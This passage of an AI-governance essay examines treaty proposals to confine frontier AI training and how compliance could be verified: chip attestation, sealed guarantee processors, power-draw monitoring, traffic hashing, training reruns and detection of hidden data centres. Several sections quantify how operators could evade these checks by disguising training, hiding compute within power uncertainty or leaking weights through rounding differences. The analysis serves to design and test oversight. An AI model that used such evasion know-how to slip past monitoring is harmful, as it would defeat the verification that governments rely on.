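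OpenAI's isolation measures confine the model, whereas the treaty proposals also confine the developer. OpenAI still decides what to train, how much computation to use and when to resume after a halt, and it can change its own rules. The measures do show that a large developer can train frontier models offline and stop jobs quickly, which makes these parts of the confinement plans look practical. Withholding an operating licence could take days or weeks to stop a job.

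OpenAI has also moved towards the kind of approval that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a goal, since AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, a board with legal power would judge such a document, while OpenAI currently sets its own standard. OpenAI has said it will support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

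### Objections to confinement

Confinement could also stop safety research. Researchers who want to know how a more capable model behaves, or whether a new training method makes it more honest, need to train models. The draft treaty allows exemptions for safety evaluations, even above the main limit if inspectors supervise them. It also leaves researchers free to study existing models. But many safety techniques are training methods, so inspectors would have to add them to the approved list before anyone could use them in a supervised run.

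Some AI companies hope that AI will soon do much of the safety research itself, in which case a long halt would delay a solution to the safety problem. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve it or may not be trustworthy enough to help, and they call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble". This reply is more convincing if one expects the next few generations of models to be dangerous, because there may then be no safe way to study them. If they are fairly safe to study, the treaty gives up useful evidence.

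A halt could also reward countries that stay outside it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. They propose letting members buy and use AI chips under supervision and denying sales to everyone else by default. Members could also impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, act to disrupt a project outside the treaty. Aguirre would start with an American pause, which the United States could lift if other countries did not follow.

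The offer of chips should be effective at getting countries that cannot make their own to join the treaty. It is much less effective with China, which has its own chip industry, so China must be a founder because other members cannot simply pressure it into joining later. The threat to disrupt foreign projects might deter small countries, but using it against a nuclear power could be more dangerous than the project.

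Finally, whoever approves the research would gain a lot of power. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but considers that safer than a government merging with the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse central control of chips and the monitoring of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and transparency. Hastings-Woodhouse adds internal auditors, a protected way for staff to object and a plan in case someone inside the project tries to seize power.

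The comparison with the present course persuades only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. It also does not help countries outside the deciding group. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, each with a veto. An Indian university wanting to run a supervised experiment would need written permission from both, while India could not veto American or Chinese experiments. Scher and colleagues allow for more members, but every new veto would make it harder to approve research or change the rules.

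## How compliance could be verified

Every plan to confine AI research depends on outsiders being able to check compliance. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would each have to establish that no data centre in the other's country had secretly trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Neither country would want the other to see its model weights, code or user data.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. The eight proposals they compared concentrate on monitored chips, but verification is likely to fail first on hidden ones.

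At a known data centre, inspectors need to confirm that the operator's declared work happened as described and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, and most methods are much better at one than the other.

### Attestation

According to Ansari, the H100 already has the main parts needed for attestation: a secret key fused into the chip at the factory, and a startup check that accepts only signed firmware. When the chip starts, it computes a short code, called a hash, from its firmware. Any change to the firmware produces a completely different hash. The inspector then sends a random number, as in a location check, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

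The inspector learns which chip replied and what firmware it runs. In confidential mode, the chip's reply can also cover the program that is using the chip. The weights and the data stay secret.

All of this assumes that nobody has extracted the key, that the approved software has no exploitable flaw and that the manufacturer is honest. A Chinese inspector would rely on certificates from an American company and on a chip that the company designed. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach.

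A verifier who knows which program ran still can't tell what it was used for. The same training program can produce a small medical model or a forbidden large one, so the approved software would have to count operations or keep a log. Ansari adds that confidential mode could not yet cover work spread over many chips. Ansari's source for this dates from April 2025, and Nvidia has since added encryption to the links between its Blackwell chips.

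### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. The design has three main parts:

1. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
2. It issues the signed receipts for training described earlier, which add up to one claim about the whole job, such as that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.
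3. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also blow fuses that make the AI chip useless.

An outsider learns whether the claim is true, but not the exact number of operations, the code or the data. The circuit that responds to tampering works independently of the guarantee processor, so nobody should be able to trigger it remotely.

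The design assumes that the enclosure can withstand a government's engineers, and that every party trusts the guarantee processor. The proposal therefore calls for publishing the whole design and letting the parties monitor the supply chain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that the processor needs a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers, and should ideally use signatures that a quantum computer could not forge. A laboratory could certify the processor much as existing security modules are certified under the FIPS 140-3 standard. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor.

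The guarantee processor could also block the chip if the owner did not install regular firmware updates, for example every three months. A device that owners accepted as a measuring instrument would then work much like an operating licence. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

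### Measuring power from outside

An operator who has tampered with a chip can make it report false data but cannot easily fake the electric current it draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open AI models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

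The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training. A version of the software built to resist evasion detected at least 99% of the training in three cases, even though it had no examples of the disguise being used. In the fourth case it detected between 48% and 88%, but adding a second test raised this to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during the work that an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. Unlike teaching software to recognise training, this needs no examples of cheating. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training mixed into ordinary service, with a median delay of three seconds.

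In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips separately would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate accurately, but inspectors would still need to combine evidence from many chips before investigating.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point, because inspectors make them on the operator's own chips. If inspectors forget a legitimate kind of work, the alarm stays on whenever the chip does that work, so they will notice the mistake. If the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must control the recording and occasionally run known training to test the alarm. He tested on a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and his disguises were not designed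 to evade this detector. A real data centre runs many models, and inspectors would have to record them all.

A power meter for the whole building may also help detect AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled a data centre in which the chips train in step, alternating between calculation and communication about once a second. In the model, the regular rise and fall in power is visible at the facility's meter, and hiding it is expensive. This result still needs testing at a real site.

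#### How much computation a power meter can rule out

It is much harder to measure how much computation took place than to recognise its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from this relation:

**power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead**

The meter shows only the total energy used. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, it varied by a factor of two. A high reading may therefore mean that the declared work used a lot of energy per operation, or that it used little but shared the chip with other work.

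Hidden work has to fit within this uncertainty about energy, and also within the time that the declared work leaves free. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With the A100 measurements, the limit is approximately:

**hidden work ≤ the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − *h*)**

The result is a fraction of the chip's full capacity at 16 bits. The second term includes a 2 because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The limit is highest at *h* = 0.42, where it reaches 1.16, so an inspector with only the power reading could not rule out that the chip had done more hidden work than its full 16-bit capacity. A cheater might not achieve that much in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of that capacity.

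Inspectors can narrow the uncertainty if they can also rerun the declared work under known conditions to see how much energy it should take. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the detection limit falls to 0.059. If this also held for a site with 100,000 H100s, hidden work could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days, but 10^26 FLOP would take more than six months. Power measurements could therefore help to enforce a high cap on training, but they are far too imprecise to enforce the cap in the draft treaty.

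### Recording what enters and leaves

A developer who trains a secret model usually wants to take it out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world:

1. The device removes places in the traffic where someone could hide a message, for instance by evening out the timing.
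2. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the declared work really produced those data.

The inspectors never see the data. Each side supplies some of the components and watches the other side's through passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing it. Neither side has to trust a processor the other has made. This helps because there is no reliable way yet to prove to a suspicious government that a complex chip contains no hidden changes.

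The inspectors need to check only a small sample. If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how much traffic there is.

The scheme assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so someone must guard against hidden radios and other channels. The data centre's ordinary answers could also carry hidden information, because rounding can make repeated computations differ slightly and inspectors have to tolerate small differences. For 200,000 fully busy chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives identical results every time would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published such software for its V4 model.

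Even a perfect device of this kind would only make it hard to take the results of secret training out of the building, and would not stop the training itself.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

Ansari describes a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 for checking a developer's account of a training run. Firmware on the chips would regularly save the model's weights and compute hashes of them. Inspectors would later examine the records from a sample of chips. Shavit's scheme and its successors work broadly like this:

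1. The developer commits to the starting weights, the program and the order of the training data by handing over their hashes.
2. The system saves the state of the model at regular intervals during training and records a hash each time.
3. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, after the developer can no longer change the record.
4. A cluster that both sides trust loads the saved state from the start of each interval and repeats the training steps.
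5. The inspectors compare the result with the next saved state.

Verifiers have to check short intervals of training because a complete run has no single correct result. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models. But a few training steps from a known state with known data should give the same result apart from rounding. *OVIG* (2026) therefore bases its tolerance on the differences between honest computations.

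Suppose a developer divides a run into 100,000 intervals and falsifies 1% of them. Rerunning 300 randomly chosen intervals has a 95% chance of including a false one and takes 0.3% of the original computation. If the developer falsified ten intervals, the same 300 checks would find one about 3% of the time.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proves that an honest record always passes its version of the test. Ensuring that a dishonest record fails is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem because a developer could design code and data to deceive a partial rerun.

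The trusted cluster has to process the real weights and data, but it can report only whether the results match. Building it may be the hardest part politically, since each country would have to believe that the other could not steal anything from the cluster. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the cluster, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

A successful rerun confirms what the developer declared but does not reveal work the developer left out, so inspectors also need the full accounting of the chips' capacity described earlier. A power meter helps with this accounting, and rerunning the work makes the meter's reading more informative.

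### How the methods back one another up

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, then grouped the available methods into six layers:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chip | Most detailed view of the chip's work | Requires trust in the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| 2. Network taps and guarantee processors | Some versions can go on existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
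| 3. Power sensors combined with reruns | Can go on existing chips | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Need no new technology | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| 5. Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Some people can lie without detection |
| 6. National intelligence | May work without the other country's consent | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

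If a chip had a hidden flaw that let it sign false statements, the power sensors could still reveal undeclared training. If the operator tampered with the sensors, an engineer who had helped might report it. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time and failed independently, they would all miss it only 2.7% of the time.

The layers may not be independent, though. Network taps and reruns may both send their data to the same trusted cluster, so a government that compromised the cluster could defeat both layers at once. Power sensors and network taps also work only at sites inspectors know about. Detecting a secret site would depend heavily on information from staff and intelligence agencies.

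The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Such projects need many employees, which gives whistleblowers and interviewers a better chance of exposing a violation. Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

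### How ready the technology is

Ansari's ratings from April 2026 show a large difference between checking a cooperative company and checking a hostile government:

| Method | Ansari's rating | Evidence or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on site | Available now | Long experience in other fields, but they need many staff |
| Attestation of firmware | Near-term, building on commercial products | Available since the H100, though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses it only on newer chips |
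| Attestation of a whole job | Needs research | Hardest against an owner with physical access |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | Needs research | Under two years to design and test a simple version; several years for high security |
| Power measurement | Available now for rough checks; near-term for recognising AI work | Tests on single H200s in 2026 |
| Rerunning of training | Needs research | Several published protocols |
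| Hashing of all network traffic | Not rated | A small team could build a demonstration in a few months |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a guarantee processor would take less than two years, and they think owners could add one version to existing chips. No working prototype of the full design has appeared since. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* itself says that early versions may have to compromise on security and handle only simpler rules.

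Power measurement has made the clearest progress since Ansari's assessment. He noted that nobody had systematically tested power-based classifiers against operators who try to evade them, and Gargiulo and Kulp did so within months. The network device still exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect its parts to cost less than the engineers' time, but a small demonstration would not show how the device performs at a site with 100,000 chips.

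#### How secure the hardware is

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken current confidential-computing protections, and the makers say these protections do not cover physical attacks. A government that wanted to break a treaty would own the hardware and could take as long as it needed to attack it.

How much this matters depends on who is cheating. Ansari expects commercial companies to attack mainly the software, and signed firmware is a good defence against that. A well-funded criminal group could also attack individual chips physically. A government could take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. The government would do better to alter the chips during design or manufacture, because one change could affect a whole production run.

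Cameras, seals and resident inspectors at a declared site can compensate for some weaknesses that take time alone with the chips to exploit, but not for weaknesses the manufacturer built in. Current chips are therefore secure enough for checks on companies that have a lot to lose, but their attestation shouldn't be the only evidence in an agreement between rival governments.

### Bringing new chips under monitoring

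New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow each one through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored data centre. They could also compare the number of finished chips with the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the capacity of the packaging plants, which would make it harder to leave chips out of the official count.

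If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes the task solvable today, provided the countries involved agree. Inspectors would need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan. Their analysis leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors.

A lower compute threshold makes it easier to steal enough chips in transit to break the rules, but the rest can still be tracked. A secret factory for simpler chips might eventually become practical, but it would probably still be larger and easier to find than a secret data centre with enough chips to break the rules.

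Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. But tracking only works for recorded chips, and an agreement made now would begin with millions of chips already in use.

### Finding hidden chips

Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the company. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

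Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one secret cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. A cluster that large would be hard to hide, so the danger is that the missing chips are spread across many smaller sites.

#### Why small sites are hard to see

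Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. A site of this size can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on such small buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. About 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

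In the test behind this estimate, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This was a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner who tries to hide a site can make even a large one hard to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

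A site just below the satellite limit can still carry out training runs that governments would want to regulate. The 10,000 H100s from the earlier example would need 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than three days to reach 10^24. As developers find more efficient training methods, governments will have to lower the threshold to cover equally capable models. Inspectors will then have to find smaller sites, which are harder to distinguish because more ordinary buildings resemble them.

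The other two tasks do not get harder as quickly, because inspectors can still switch off a known chip and count chips at a factory, whatever the threshold is. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first.

#### Looking for them through the power grid

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic about detecting small sites. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical American households. They would also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. Only 0.8% of larger buildings in one sample had similarly steady consumption. A site with its own electricity meter should therefore be fairly easy to find.

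Electricity companies already do something similar. BC Hydro in Canada combined data from its power lines and customer meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, many of whom probably used about as much electricity as a 16-chip site. The company reduced the theft by more than 80%.

A site behind the meter of a much larger business is harder to detect. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal 16 H100s. For a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP within two years, a developer would need about 130 of them. The chance that *k* random inspections find at least one is approximately:

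**1 − (1 − 130 ÷ 235,000)^*k***

This reaches 95% after about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year. That looks manageable, since the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year.

But with a lower limit, the developer needs fewer sites, so inspectors are less likely to find one. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year, or about 40,000 if the developer could also hide chips in much larger businesses. By the same method, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, would need only one or two sites, and finding one would take around 100,000 inspections a year.

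These estimates assume accurate grid data and no private power supply. These assumptions are plausible if the American government is looking for a company that breaks American law, but much less plausible if a government is hiding the chips, because it could also falsify the data. Parshall says that AI wrote the paper's appendices and most of its footnotes, which contain much of the technical detail, so other researchers should check the calculations before anyone plans inspections around them.

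Parshall expects that one or two technicians could maintain 130 small secret sites, although electricians and the host businesses' staff might notice something. Whistleblower programmes would have fewer potential informants at these sites than at a large data centre.

Checks on declared chips remain useful even if small sites escape monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that under most plausible rules, the monitored chips would include those in all the largest data centres. Someone who discovered a better training method at a secret site could not use it in those data centres without risking detection.

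### What inspectors could establish today

With full access to a declared data centre, inspectors could already count its chips and use seals and cameras to check that none had left. They could also confirm that chips meant to be switched off stayed off. A chip without power cannot compute, so this check requires no trust in its firmware.

Counting chips also gives a firm upper limit on computation, as an invoice does for a cloud company. If a site had 1,000 H100s, inspectors who knew nothing about its work could still be confident that it had not completed a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month, but they could not rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP.

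Counting chips is almost useless at a busy site with 100,000 of them, because they could exceed any of the proposed limits while doing ordinary work. Inspectors would have to read the code, watch the jobs and interview the staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready. A national regulator might be able to demand this access from companies under its authority, but a government would be much less willing to give it to a rival.

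Power sensors, network taps and simple guarantee processors could reduce how much access inspectors need without replacing the chips, if engineers can make them work on large clusters. Proving the strongest claims, such as that a large cluster did only its declared work, without seeing the code or trusting the owner, would probably require new chips with security features that all sides had helped to check. The guarantees from these new chips would not cover the millions of chips already in use. Until the new chips were available, governments that signed a strict treaty would have to let foreign inspectors see far more than they do now, or switch off the chips whose work nobody could check.

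## The case for technical limits and the objections to it

Governments would accept verification this intrusive only if the limits were worth having. The argument that they are has five premises:

1. Dangerous AI abilities need a lot of compute.
2. Few companies and countries can make the necessary chips, and this will stay true for long enough to matter.
3. A limit on compute can stop harmful work and spare harmless work.
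4. A limit can hold against an owner who is determined to remove it.
5. The benefits exceed the costs in privacy, security, trust and concentrated power.

Export controls, domestic laws and treaties rely on different premises, so a doubt about one premise doesn't count equally against all three policies.

### Dangerous abilities need a lot of compute

Developers' spending suggests that compute matters a lot. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). New abilities have also tended to appear first in the largest models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which showed new abilities in mathematics and coding and was probably the first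 model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Some dangerous abilities need very little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in three days at 40% utilisation. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. No practical limit on compute would stop a project that small, so the premise that dangerous abilities require a lot of compute can be true only of general-purpose models.

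Even general-purpose models need less compute than most outsiders had assumed. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside it.

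The next day, a forum user argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this looked like very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that training Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If training has since become about three times as efficient, an equally good model would still take about 10^26 FLOP. These are informed guesses, but he is right that the compute used to train the most dangerous models matters more than the compute used for typical ones.

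The final training run also uses only a small part of the compute a developer needs. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and to the experiments that make an efficient training run possible. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but a competitor who learns the results of a developer's experiments doesn't have to repeat them.

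#### How quickly a threshold erodes

If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls as follows:

**compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*^*t***

Estimates of *g* differ. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, which makes *g* about 2.5. For more recent models, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6. The table shows when successively smaller clusters could train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if each run lasts 290 days:

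| Cluster | Compute available | At 2.5-fold a year | At 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP | Today | Today |
| 1,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 H100s (one shipping container) | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 H100s | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 years | 3.6 years |

A regulator would therefore have to lower a threshold tenfold every 15 to 30 months to keep it covering the same level of ability. In 2.6 to 5 years, developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP models while staying under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. This explains why the treaty's designers also want to restrict research on better training methods.

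The dollar cost falls even faster because hardware also improves. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that continues, the $140 million run would cost about $11 million after two years at the slower rate of efficiency gains and $2 million at the faster one.

These projections are rough. Gains come in jumps, and many help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this difference with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one technique multiplies the efficiency of a 10^20 FLOP run by 1.1 and that of a 10^25 FLOP run by four. If much of the recent progress is like this, small clusters will catch up later than the table suggests.

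The cost of using a finished model is falling even faster than the cost of training one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year. The price fell 75-fold a year when an ability was new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Part of the decline may come from shrinking profit margins, because a company can briefly charge more for an ability that no competitor offers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

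The 13-fold figure shows how soon a small group could afford to use a dangerous model that someone else had trained, but not when the group could train one itself. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

#### Why the leaders may stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level for the same money. By the time a small company can reproduce one dangerous ability, the largest developers may already have found a more dangerous one. Rules for the largest developers would then still cover the most capable models, but they would miss smaller developers' models with the older abilities.

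This model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new methods and that each uses only models it has trained itself. But the leaders increase their spending sharply each year and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. Published weights, theft and distillation narrow it. The lead also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys a noticeably better product.

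A lead makes the world safer only if the leader's model can protect people from everyone else's. That may be possible in computer security, where a better model can find and fix flaws first, but perhaps not in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a poison designed by a slightly worse one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the first appearance of an ability and its spread the "critical period". A compute limit can't make this period permanent, but it can lengthen it, which is useful if governments use the time to prepare defences.

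Regulators could also limit pretraining loss instead of compute. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on it. A more efficient training method would not help a developer get under a limit on loss, because models that predict text equally well have the same loss whether they took 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to train. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on loss would also be much harder to build into hardware than a limit on operations, because a chip can't calculate a comparable loss without data identifying the model and test text it is processing.

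### Chip supply stays concentrated

China is the most likely source of AI chips outside American control, and Huawei is its leading designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. The best version of Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100.

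Memory is the main bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The estimated sources of memory for Huawei's 2026 output show how dependent it still is:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
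| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times its entire Chinese supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is at least half of Nvidia's output in 2026, but only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

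Huawei tries to compensate for slow chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips at high speed, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. Huawei's 8,192-chip system is due at the end of 2026. Distant chips in that system share parts of the network, so its real speed depends heavily on how well the software keeps communication between nearby chips. Huawei's software is still weak. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

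China can train large models despite its small share of world chip production. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) still puts that capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days at 40% utilisation. If Huawei's software halved the utilisation, the run would still take less than two and a half months. The concentration of chip production therefore gives the United States a large advantage in total compute, but it doesn't let American chip companies enforce a worldwide cap of 10^26 FLOP.

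#### Do controls hasten self-sufficiency?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls give Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. These customers bring in revenue and report faults, which helps Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI describes this cycle as real but still at an early stage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible. If the claim is accurate, DeepSeek's failure with R2 is weak evidence of what Chinese hardware can do now.

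However, the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when the United States allowed them. More American sales might therefore not have kept China dependent. Developers still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

The effect also depends on what the United States withholds. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on memory and manufacturing equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. A government that cared only about delaying China's self-sufficiency might sell the chips and withhold the equipment, but the chips would give China a lot of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would provide more compute than China could produce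 itself until 2028 or 2029. The roughly 900,000 H200s that the January 2026 rule could have allowed would about equal Huawei's output that year.

Technical limits could also push buyers in other countries towards Huawei, if its chips came without a location check or an expiring licence. But Huawei can't supply many chips at present. Buyers therefore seem fairly unlikely to find another source of the best chips in large numbers before about 2030, which gives designers a few years to introduce a mechanism.

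### A limit can stop harmful work and spare harmless work

Most people who use AI chips never come near the proposed thresholds. A university department with 100 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, so a cap of 10^25 on a training run would not affect it. Even with a cap of 10^24, a regulator could have examined every model above the cap, since there were only 50 to 100 of them by mid-2025.

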